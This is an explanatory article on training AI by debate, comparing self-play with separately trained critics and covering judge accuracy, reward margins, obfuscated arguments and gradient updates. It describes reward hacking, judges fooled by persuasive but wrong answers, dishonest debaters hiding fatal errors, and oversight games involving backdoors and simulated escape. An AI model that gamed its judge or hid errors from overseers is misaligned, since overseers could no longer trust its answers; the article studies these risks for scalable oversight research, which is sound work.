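# Training AI by debate: one model arguing with itself or a separately trained critic

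## What are the two designs?

Debate trains an AI system to answer questions when its supervisor cannot reliably check the answers. The system proposes an answer, an opponent looks for flaws in it, and a judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict. The system earns reward if the judge accepts the answer, and the opponent earns reward if the judge rejects it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method with a single model playing both sides. The opponent can also be a second model, with its own parameters, that only criticises.

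### Answers the judge cannot check

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a single number called the reward for each attempt, and shifts toward whatever scored well. The policy is the part that learns. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a mapping from everything the system has seen and done so far to a probability for each possible next action. For a language model, the history is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. In debate training, the policy is the model the developer intends to deploy, and its weights (or parameters) are the numbers inside it that training adjusts.

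Reinforcement learning needs a source of reward. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program can compare the policy's answer with the reference. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. No such program exists for good writing or open-ended research, so developers use a judge, either a person or another language model. When the judge is a model, this is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that human labels are expensive and that developers usually collect them in advance, so the labels increasingly describe an older version of the policy. Model judges produce labels of uneven quality and are easy to fool.

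The trouble grows as the policy gets stronger. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Nobody could have trained it by rewarding the moves that experts approved of, because some of its moves looked strange or wrong to them. Go also has a final score, but where there is only a judge, a policy can raise its reward by being right or by looking right, and the training algorithm rewards both alike. Leike and colleagues reproduce a run on an Atari game in which an agent trained against a fixed, learned model of the reward. The model's score kept rising while the actual game score plummeted, an example of reward hacking. Judge hacking is the form of this in which a policy wins the verdict by exploiting the judge's errors.

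Debate tries to help the judge without replacing it. One participant, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it. The other, the critic, looks for flaws in the answer and explains them. In a long proof, for example, the judge only has to decide whether the step the critic points to is wrong, instead of finding the bad step unaided. The proposer and critic are roles, so one model can play both or two models can play one each.

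### The game of 2018

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version of their game in five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

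"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising a judge on where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. This alone tells the judge little, since there may be a better place the judge has not thought of. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would have chosen Bali after Bob's first statement, but Alaska after Alice's reply. So the debate continues, even if the judge already feels sure, until one side resigns because it no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind.

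This exchange leaves out many considerations, such as the beaches, the weather in February and the option of Hawaii. The full case for a destination is a tree of points and counterpoints, too large to show to anyone, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both players are strong, each picks the most damaging reply available, so that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is probably better by watching one game to the end, without being able to judge any single move. The rule is harsh on a player who changes her answer. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to her first proposal.

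Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, gives the idea a formal shape. Replace the human judge with a fast procedure $H$ that outputs true or false. Alone, $H$ can settle only the questions that it can answer directly, $H(q)$. If one agent supplies a supporting argument $x$, then $H$ can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$: is there an argument that passes the check? Adding an opponent gives

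$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y),$$

which asks whether there is an argument $x$ that still passes whatever reply $y$ the opponent makes. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes.

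Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and it relies on the strong assumptions that the players have unlimited computing power and that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. Still, the formula shows why the opponent's skill matters. "Whatever reply $y$ the opponent makes" is a strong test only if the opponent finds a damaging reply whenever one exists. With a weak critic, the test covers only the replies the critic finds.

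The proposal depends on its central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because a lie gives the opponent a way to win. Both can be truthful because they choose what to defend. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question and say it may hold in some settings but not others. They also worried that training might never settle on honesty even where it is the best strategy, because agents that have stopped lying may forget how to catch a lie.

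"AI Safety via Debate" offered one small experiment as evidence, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two players took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had declared in advance. The true digit won on 88.9% of the images, or 74.4% when the dishonest player did not have to commit to one false digit. Both players were search procedures with full access to the judge. They learned nothing and could not misreport a pixel. The experiment therefore supports the claim about the game under very favorable conditions, but it did not test whether training leads models to play well.

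Kovařík and Carey prove something similar in a simplified setting where each statement truthfully reveals one feature and the judge updates perfectly on what it has seen. If the answer depends on at most $N$ features and each side gets $N$ statements, optimal play produces the truth, because either side can reveal all the relevant features by itself. The guarantee no longer holds when there are fewer statements than relevant features. They think misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer on questions such as which of two immigration policies is more beneficial.

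The debate can be dropped after training. Irving and colleagues note that it is enough to stop after step 2, when the agents have stated their answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about experiments at Google DeepMind, likewise keep only the proposer's first response at deployment. So they mostly do not care what the critic does, even if it lies, as long as the proposer's answers are correct and well behaved. They mention that a developer could also run full debates in deployment to catch bad behaviour, but their purpose is to train a better policy.

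### From votes to reward

In the 2018 game, both agents offer an answer. Much of the later work uses an asymmetric form in which only the proposer answers, the critic responds, and the judge rules only on the proposer's answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the paper behind the blog post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model in this form on competition-style mathematics. A smaller, weaker language model, which stayed fixed during training, judged whether the proposer's final answer was correct.

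They drew eight independent verdicts from the judge for each debate and set the proposer's reward to the fraction that accepted its answer. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the proposer receives $6/8 = 0.75$ and the critic receives $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$. If the critic had found a dropped minus sign and explained it well enough to change four of those six verdicts, the rewards would swap, with 0.25 for the proposer and 0.75 for the critic. Averaging over several verdicts lets the critic learn before it can win outright, because each extra verdict it changes adds 0.125 to its reward.

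These rewards don't depend on whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer that six verdicts accept still earns 0.75, and a critic that persuades the judge to reject a correct answer earns the same reward as one that exposes an error. The hope is that exposing an error is easier than discrediting a correct answer.

Kovařík and Carey give the textbook definition of a zero-sum game, in which one player's payoff is always minus the other's, $u_2 = -u_1$. Rewards of 0.75 and 0.25 do not fit this definition because they add up to 1. A game whose payoffs always add up to the same number is called constant-sum, and it can be converted to a zero-sum game. Here, subtracting one half from each reward gives $+0.25$ and $-0.25$. Because the subtraction is the same for every outcome, it doesn't change either player's ranking of the outcomes or the equilibria. The game in Kenton and colleagues' work departs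 slightly from constant-sum because they penalize a critic that exceeds its word limit and replace a player's whole reward with $-1$ if its output lacks the required format, and the opponent gains nothing from either penalty.

Other experiments set up the roles differently. In the format of Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with the proposer's answer. They used this format to measure how well judges label answers, and trained neither debater. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained their debaters on a reading test with two candidate answers. They assigned the sides, so a debater had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas in the 2018 game each agent picks the answer it will defend.

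### Whose weights, and when they change

In the original proposal, the answering model plays both sides of the debate. Irving and colleagues wanted to train debaters through self-play, the way programs such as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against themselves. They liked the symmetry, since two players with the same weights have the same abilities, and they even considered letting each player read the other's internal activations. Kenton and colleagues based their debates on this plan. One model plays the proposer under one prompt and the critic under another. Each training batch contains attempts in both roles, and both adjust the same weights.

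The model's rewards as proposer and critic do not cancel out, because Kenton and colleagues train it on only one turn per problem. Their algorithm picks that turn at random, holds the earlier turns fixed, draws several versions of the chosen turn and updates the model using only those versions. The model thus learns which critiques of a given solution worked from one problem, and which solutions survived from another.

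In the same year, Leike and colleagues proposed a different division of labour, in which an agent that has already been trained helps a person evaluate the next one. Their example is an agent that learns to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the person far too long, so an assistant summarises the plot, checks the grammar and assesses the flow of the prose, all of which is easier than writing the book. The assistant need not be an opponent, but having one system produce work and another help judge it is the basic arrangement of a separate critic, meaning a critic with its own parameters.

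Leike and colleagues added that the agents could train one after another or jointly, could share parameters, and could even be copies of one agent playing against each other. This list mixes the decision about where the critic's weights come from with the decision about when they change, as does much of the later discussion.

There are four main options for the critic's weights. The critic can use the policy's own weights with a different prompt ("shared weights"). It can use an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a large model that both roles share. It can start as a full copy of the policy and then diverge from it. Or it can be a different model, either stronger or weaker. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a weaker model, whose critiques guide a stronger model's revisions, and then trains the stronger model to adopt the improved behaviour. The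 two models don't compete for a judge's verdict, so this is an example of a separate critic but not of debate.

A developer has three options for when to train the critic. The critic can stay frozen while the policy trains, usually after some training of its own. The developer can instead pause occasionally to retrain the critic on the policy's newer answers. Or both can learn during the same run, which is called co-training. *Critique-RL* (2025) updates a critic while the policy stays fixed, and *MADA-RL* (2026) trains critics on a dataset that includes answers from an earlier round by the proposers, which it calls generators. Researchers who lack the resources to train a model sometimes imitate training with best-of-N, drawing N answers or critiques and keeping the one with the highest score.

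| Critic's weights | Frozen | Retrained at intervals | Co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own, with another prompt | Impossible while the policy trains, since every update also changes the critic | The critic role trains only in some phases, but drifts in between | Self-play, as in Irving and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues |
| An adapter on a shared model | The critic holds still only if the shared model does too | The adapter gets a refit to newer answers | The adapter learns alongside the policy |
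| A separate copy of the same model | A snapshot of the policy from some earlier moment | A newer snapshot, or more training for the old one | Two full models learn side by side |
| A different model | An outside model that the developer can query but not change | The outside model trains on newer answers, if the developer has access to its weights | Two unlike models learn side by side |

The top left cell means that a developer who shares weights cannot train against a fixed opponent, because training the proposer also changes the critic, even if the critic's own turns produce no updates. With separate weights, every schedule is available, but the developer has to plan for capability matching, which means keeping the critic strong enough to find and explain the flaws in the policy's answers.

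Comparisons between the two designs often change both whether the critic shares the policy's weights and whether it learns during training. Kenton and colleagues mention preliminary runs in which frozen critics, called through an API (a connection to a model that someone else hosts), replaced the co-trained one. These runs did about as well as training with no critic, or worse, and the researchers conclude that co-training is essential. That may be right, but the frozen critics also used different weights from the self-play critic, and the paper gives no figures for these runs. Testing a critic that has its own weights and learns alongside the policy would separate the two explanations. Kenton and colleagues discuss separate weights as a memory problem, since they would double the memory that the run needs.

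## Does the critic have to be as capable as the policy?

Irving and colleagues argued that the two debaters need roughly equal strength, because a much stronger proposer could lie in ways that the critic cannot refute. After reading a failed attack and a smooth reply, the judge would reward the lie. This is a good argument for shared weights, but they treat capability as a single quantity. A critic has to notice a flaw, put it into words and convince a judge, and a model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

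### Matched players

In self-play, the critic automatically matches the policy's capability because both roles use the same parameters, so whatever the model learns about organic chemistry as the proposer is also available to it as the critic. A separate critic may not match the policy, and a frozen one falls behind as the policy improves.

Irving and colleagues go further and suggest letting the players read each other's activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. If the critic could see what the proposer had computed on its earlier turns, it could easily detect an intentional lie, but it could not always refute the lie, because the judge still sees only the words. Training would have to treat these activations as fixed inputs. Otherwise the updates could shape the proposer's internal computation to steer the critic's replies. The idea particularly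 suits players that share weights, because two copies of one network encode information in the same way. A critic from another model family would first have to learn the proposer's encoding.

Even when both players are equally capable, the order of moves can give one an advantage. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the second player had the advantage because it could follow any winning plan open to the first player by ignoring the move just made. In games with six pixels where the liar could change which digit it claimed, the honest player won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the gap was smaller, with the honest player winning 90.4% of games moving second and 87.4% moving first.

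Irving and colleagues suggested three remedies. The players can speak simultaneously, which makes the game symmetric but perhaps noisier and harder to learn. They can hold two debates with the order swapped, which doubles what the judge has to read. Or, if the judge can give graded scores instead of just a win or loss, the disadvantaged player can get a handicap, like the 6.5 points the second player gets in Go.

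These remedies suit a game in which both players state an answer. They help less in the asymmetric form, where the critic must read the answer before attacking it, so the opening moves can't be simultaneous. A handicap also does nothing when the reward is the fraction of verdicts in the proposer's favour, as in the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, because subtracting a constant doesn't change which behaviour earns more reward. In the asymmetric form, the proposer and critic have different tasks as well as different positions in the game, and identical weights have to be good at both tasks.

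### What a weak critic does to the reward

A constructed example shows what is at stake. Suppose that, after hearing the critic, the judge rejects wrong answers at rate $d$ and right answers at rate $f$. The proposer earns 1 when the judge accepts and 0 when the judge rejects. A right answer then earns $1-f$ on average and a wrong answer earns $1-d$, so honesty pays better by

$$(1-f)-(1-d) = d-f.$$

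Hold $f$ at 0.1 and let the policy outgrow its critic, so that $d$ falls:

| $d$: wrong answers rejected | A right answer earns | A wrong answer earns | Margin for honesty, $d-f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In the last row, a wrong answer passes more often than it fails, but a right answer still earns more. By this arithmetic, the critic doesn't have to be as capable as the policy, because any critic with $d$ above $f$ pushes the policy in the right direction.

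Other things besides accuracy can also raise the policy's reward. If a policy gives right answers with probability $p$, its average reward is $(1-d)+p(d-f)$. Raising accuracy by ten percentage points therefore earns 0.07 with the critic in the first row and 0.03 with the one in the last. Now suppose that a confident tone earns the policy an extra 0.05 whether or not the answer is right. That is less than it gains from ten points of accuracy against the strong critic but more than it gains against the weak one, and the tone is probably easier to learn. The weak critic's margin is also harder to measure. If each verdict is independent, measuring a margin of 0.3 with the same relative precision as one of 0.7 takes about seven times as many verdicts.

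A critic can be more persuasive without being better. If it gets 90% of wrong answers rejected but also 60% of right ones, the margin between the two rates is 0.3, the same as for the weak critic.

The critic in the example has to notice that an answer is wrong, state the flaw, and convince the judge. If it notices 90% of wrong answers, states the flaw in 70% of those cases, and convinces the judge in 80% of the cases where it states the flaw, then $d$ is $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.8$, or about 0.5, not counting flaws that the judge spots unaided. Sharing weights mostly helps the critic notice wrong answers, and even there both roles may miss the same errors.

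### Noticing a flaw and stating it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI measured the difference between the first two steps in an early study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to imitate people on several tasks, including answering a question, saying whether an answer had a flaw, and writing a critique of the answer. They trained the models on these tasks jointly so that the answering model and the critic would be equally capable. Any information the model had about a mistake when answering should also be available when criticising.

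The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. In one example, the passage describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the question asks for the story's setting. The answer places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, since the king is "Minecraft Steve". A model might assign a high probability to the answer being flawed and still fail to write that critique.

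Saunders and colleagues found signs that models are worse at writing critiques a person would accept than at telling good answers from bad. They compared the two skills across models of increasing capability and found no clear trend of critique-writing catching up. They took this to mean that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques. The gap appeared even though the critics had the same weights as the answering model.

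People could find fault with the most capable models' answers about 20% less often than with the smallest models' answers. Even among answers in which people had found a fault, models' critiques were less often helpful when a stronger model had written the answer. So $d$ should fall if the policy grows and the critic stays the same. But when each model criticised its own answers, the larger models did better, because their skill at critique improved faster than their answers became harder to criticise. This is some of the best early evidence for letting the critic grow with the policy.

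Saunders and colleagues trained their models by imitation, and said they did not know whether the trend would hold if both the answers and the critiques were trained with reinforcement learning. They saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental. It was less clear on their synthetic tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers or sorting words, and their training data contained more critiques of the larger models' answers. The models' critiques were also much less helpful than critiques written by people.

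Imperfect critiques were still useful. The researchers asked some people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and other people to find it. Readers found the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with eight model-written critiques. The share of their criticisms that the summary's writer considered valid barely changed, from 73% to 71%. So something like $d$ went up, with little sign that people had started to accept bad objections.

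### The critic's edge over the judge

The last step, convincing the judge, also depends on the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge, on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. A computer could check whether each answer was right. In every pairing, one model played both proposer and critic, so both always had the same weights. If an equally capable critic were enough, debate should have helped in all five pairings.

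Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 14.0 to 15.7 percentage points on three of the five pairings, compared with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and nobody criticises it. One of these gains fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. On the other two pairings, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two scores. A judge who accepted every answer from a proposer that was right 60.8% of the time would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

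The pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two that failed, the judge could classify the answers about as well by reading them alone, so the critic had nothing to add. Elasky and colleagues found that all five debaters were better at checking solutions (76–91% success) than at solving problems (60–74%), so that advantage can't explain why two of the pairings failed.

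The weaker judges also made poor use of the arguments they were given. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict and counted how often it did some checking of its own. In one failed pairing, with the open-weight models gpt-oss-120B as debater and gpt-oss-20B as judge, the judge checked in 67–82% of these cases without a critic and in 16–31% with one. When there was a critic, the judge usually summarised its objection instead of testing it.

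Five pairings are a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues call their condition a well-supported hypothesis within their experiments, not an established law. The three successes also involved the most capable pairs of models, so the critic's edge over the judge may partly be a proxy for general ability.

They later added competition mathematics, which brought the number of cases to eight, and reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post they rewrote in June 2026, that debate beat consultancy in five of them. The post also has scores for judges who saw the answer and no defence of it:

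| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
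| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

In mathematics, every judge did worse after hearing the proposer defend its answer unopposed (consultancy) than after reading the answer alone. The gpt-oss pair counts as a success there because its judge did better with debate than with consultancy, but the judge did just as well by reading the answer alone, so debate only undid the harm of the one-sided defence. The comparison between debate and reading the answer alone matters most for training, because RLAIF ordinarily produces rewards using a judge that sees only the answer. By these averages, debate was clearly better in four of the eight cases.

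A commenter on the post worried that macro-F1 favours judges that happen to split their verdicts evenly. In reply, Elasky and colleagues reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. In the notation of the constructed example this is $(1-f+d)/2$, so a one-point rise in balanced accuracy means a two-point rise in the margin $d-f$. For the larger Qwen pair on code, balanced accuracy was 14.3 points higher with debate than with consultancy, so the margin was almost 29 points higher. For the smaller Qwen pair, also on code, balanced accuracy was 0.7 points lower with debate, which is well within the noise.

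The judges seem to have relied more on the critic's opinion than on its arguments. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of positive cases it caught) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop probably reflects harder questions, since those are the ones a good critic gets wrong. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judging was rubber-stamping.

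This limits how far the result applies to debate training. The critic in these experiments could agree with the proposer, and its agreement was useful information. The same commenter said the setup sounded more like a grader with some scaffolding than like adversarial debate. A critic that earns reward only when the judge rejects the answer has a reason to object every time, so the judge can't copy its opinion and has to decide whether the objection is valid. The critic may still need to classify answers better than the judge does.

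There is also an attempt to put the gap between judge and debaters on a numerical scale. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and its adversary $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

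The researchers gave models a separate rating for each role in four games. An overseer rated 400 points below its adversary in a game wins one time in eleven. The researchers plotted these ratings against a rating of general capability from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between models' replies. In debate, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were the adversaries. On most of the question sets, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were not noticeably harder to judge.

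From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed when the target model is 400 points ahead in general capability, allowing for a chain of overseers that each supervise a slightly stronger model. They estimated 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games, which involved hidden roles, backdoors in code and a simulated escape. Debate's rate is barely above chance, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. A player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins, so comparing the raw rates makes debate look better than it is.

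Both studies measure how far the judge lags behind the debaters, but neither varied the gap between the proposer and its critic. The claim that a proposer stronger than its critic can get away with lying therefore still rests largely on an argument from 2018.

### Help from a weaker critic

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* seems to show that the critic can be much weaker than the policy. In its clearest example, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 40% of 60 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and a model with 8 billion solved 71.67%. When the larger model revised its answers using the smaller one's critiques, its accuracy rose to 75%, a gain of only two problems (from 43 to 45).

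The gain was larger on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. Critiques from a small model raised a stronger model's score from 61.61% to 72.11%. But much of this gain may come from the second attempt rather than the critique. When the strong model had 16 tries at each task, it succeeded at least once on 77.82% of tasks with no revision and on 90.76% with critiques of its own answers. When the researchers reused critiques they had deliberately chosen for being bad, where possible picking ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the score was still 87.99%.

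Bad critiques did hurt the strong model on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With four attempts per question, it found a right answer to 74.75% on its own and to 68.18% after reading the bad critiques. The training method therefore keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique looks relevant. The strong model then learns to act as though it had read the critique. Its average score on IFEval rose from 61.60% to a best of 68.74%. On a separate set of science questions, its average score rose from 38.22% to a best of 42.67% but had fallen to 39.26% after the last round.

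The small critic succeeds here because the strong model cooperates with it. A hint such as "check the boundary case" is enough, since the strong model can do the check itself, correct a real error and ignore a mistaken hint. In a debate, the proposer loses reward if the objection succeeds, so it has a strong incentive to answer the same hint with a convincing argument that the boundary case is fine. A judge weaker than both models then has to decide whether to believe that argument. The critic would therefore need to name the case, show that the answer fails there, and defend the objection against a rebuttal.

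The filter also makes these experiments different from debate, because it requires a way to check whether the revised answer is correct, and debate is meant for questions where no such check exists. The experiments are reasonable evidence that a weak model can point to places worth a second look, but not that it can win an argument about what those places contain.

### Errors that neither side can find

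Complexity theory gives a better reason to hope that the honest side can be the weaker one. The 2018 PSPACE result assumed players with unlimited computing power, so it left open whether an honest player with realistic resources could keep up. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that require little work from both the honest player and the judge.

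In their simplest protocol, the proposer writes out its whole computation, the critic picks one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation takes $T$ steps, the honest player needs on the order of $T \log T$ time, only slightly more than solving the problem takes. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. This holds even if the dishonest player has unlimited computing power, because a false conclusion must depend on a false step, and a critic that can recheck every step will find it. By this standard, the critic must be capable enough to do the task itself, but it doesn't have to be as capable as a dishonest proposer.

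Brown-Cohen and colleagues also covered questions on which people disagree. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would see a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic disputes this, raters look at that study alone, and the proposer wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

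In this setting, an honest proposer is guaranteed to get a true claim accepted with probability at least 3/5, and an honest critic is guaranteed to keep the probability of a false claim being accepted to at most 2/5. In the earlier notation, $d-f$ is at least 0.2. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens this margin. The proof has to assume that small changes in the human judgements along the way don't add up to a large change in the conclusion.

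Both players must also be able to predict human judgements accurately, and the proposer must be able to write out an argument that a person could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the second condition may fail. A model may reach its answer in a few steps that only another model can assess, while the version a person could check is far too long to write down. The natural solution is to break the question into smaller ones, let the critic choose one to dispute, and repeat this with the disputed question until a person can judge what remains.

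This recursive debate has a weakness that remains even when the players are equally capable. A dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano described this problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*, after a project that tested debate with human debaters and judges.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates it with a debate over whether a large number is prime. The number is in fact the product of two huge primes. Fast tests can show that it is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose that both debaters can run such a test and the judge can't. The dishonest proposer says that the number is prime, splits the candidates for its smallest factor into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but neither player can tell which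 without factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

A critic with the same weights as the proposer can be certain that the answer is wrong and still do no better than choosing a range at random. It then picks the false claim one time in 1,000, so $d$ is close to zero. The judge could reject the answer whenever the critic reports an error somewhere, but a dishonest critic can also report one when the number is prime, so $f$ would rise along with $d$. In both cases the margin for honesty disappears.

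In the 2025 protocol, from the same three researchers as doubly-efficient debate, the critic becomes an estimator, which gives the probability that each smaller claim is true and no longer has to pick out the false one. If there is one hidden error among 1,000 claims, it can give each claim a probability of 0.999. To win, the proposer has to show that one of these estimates is significantly off, and it can't, because it doesn't know where the error is either. If the proposer breaks one claim into $q$ parts and hides an error again in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most $1/q^2$, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

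The protocol lets an honest player win with computing power comparable to its opponent's. This is a weaker guarantee than in doubly-efficient debate, where the opponent could have unlimited computing power. The theory requires the two sides to be roughly matched, as Irving and colleagues said in 2018. It also requires a stable answer, meaning one that doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly.

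For example, a dishonest estimator could give each of the 1,000 essential steps in a correct proof a probability of 0.999, which looks almost like agreement. If the doubts are independent, the probability that the whole proof is right is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. The honest proposer would have to show that an estimate of 0.999 should have been 1, which is as hard as exposing the hidden error was for the honest critic. The proposer needs a different argument that survives small doubts about its parts, and such an argument may not exist even if the proposer has as much computing power as its opponent.

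## What happens when one model is trained to play both sides?

In self-play, the same weights have to produce answers that the judge accepts and critiques that make the judge reject them. Training can teach both skills at once only if it credits each reward to the answer or critique that earned it.

### Two gradients at the same parameters

Write $a$ for the proposer's answer, $c$ for the critique, and $v$ for the share of the judge's votes that accept the answer. Give the proposer parameters $\theta_P$ and the critic parameters $\theta_C$. The proposer's expected share of the votes is

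$$J(\theta_P,\theta_C)=\mathbb{E}[v],$$

averaged over questions, answers, critiques and the judge's own randomness. The critic's expected share is $1-J$. The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises $J$ fastest. With separate weights, the proposer moves along its gradient and the critic moves against its own:

$$\theta_P \leftarrow \theta_P+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_P}J,\qquad \theta_C \leftarrow \theta_C-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_C}J.$$

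Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. With shared weights there is only one $\theta$, and it takes both steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_{\theta_P}J-\nabla_{\theta_C}J\bigr)\Big|_{\theta_P=\theta_C=\theta}.$$

The minus sign is easy to lose. If a programmer wrote $J$ as a function of the single $\theta$ and differentiated it, the gradient would be the sum of the two terms instead of their difference, and the model would learn to write critiques that help its own answers pass. Adding the critic's reward to the objective wouldn't fix this, because $J+(1-J)=1$ for all parameters, so the gradient would be zero.

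In practice, the training algorithm estimates both gradients from samples. It raises the log-probability of a piece of text in proportion to the reward that the text earned:

$$\nabla_{\theta_P}J=\mathbb{E}\bigl[v\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\bigr],\qquad -\nabla_{\theta_C}J=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-v)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(c\mid a)\bigr].$$

The algorithm multiplies the answer's log-probability only by the proposer's reward, and the critique's log-probability only by the critic's reward. Suppose the critic writes two critiques of the same answer. Six of the judge's eight votes accept the answer after the first critique, and two accept it after the second. The critiques get rewards of 0.25 and 0.75, so training makes the second kind more likely and the first kind less likely. If the algorithm instead applied the debate's total reward to all the text in the debate, both debates would get a reward of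 1, and the model would learn nothing from comparing the two critiques.

Training algorithms usually subtract an average reward before each update, so that text becomes more likely if it earns more than average and less likely if it earns less. This average should also be separate for each role. If the judge accepts 80% of answers, a proposer that earns 0.75 is slightly below its average, and a critic that earns 0.25 is slightly above. With a shared average of 0.5, both updates would have the wrong sign. These errors cancel out over enough samples, but they make each update much noisier.

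The shared update adds the two roles' steps together, so it moves the weights fastest where the same change helps both roles. Getting better at algebra, for example, helps the proposer solve problems and the critic find mistakes. Unfortunately, getting better at impressing the judge also helps both roles. Changes that help one role but hurt the other partly cancel out.

Two players that learn at the same time can also go in circles as each adapts to the other. The textbook example is $J=xy$, where the proposer controls $x$ and the critic controls $y$. The players are in balance when both numbers are zero, but each pair of simultaneous steps multiplies their squared distance from that point by $1+\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so they spiral outward. With $\eta=0.1$, the squared distance grows 2.7-fold in 100 steps. With a quarter of that learning rate, the players need 400 steps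 to turn through about the same angle, and the squared distance grows only 1.28-fold. A shared network can circle in the same way if the role prompts let it store the proposer's and critic's behavior in different parameters.

### Early attempts on a reading test

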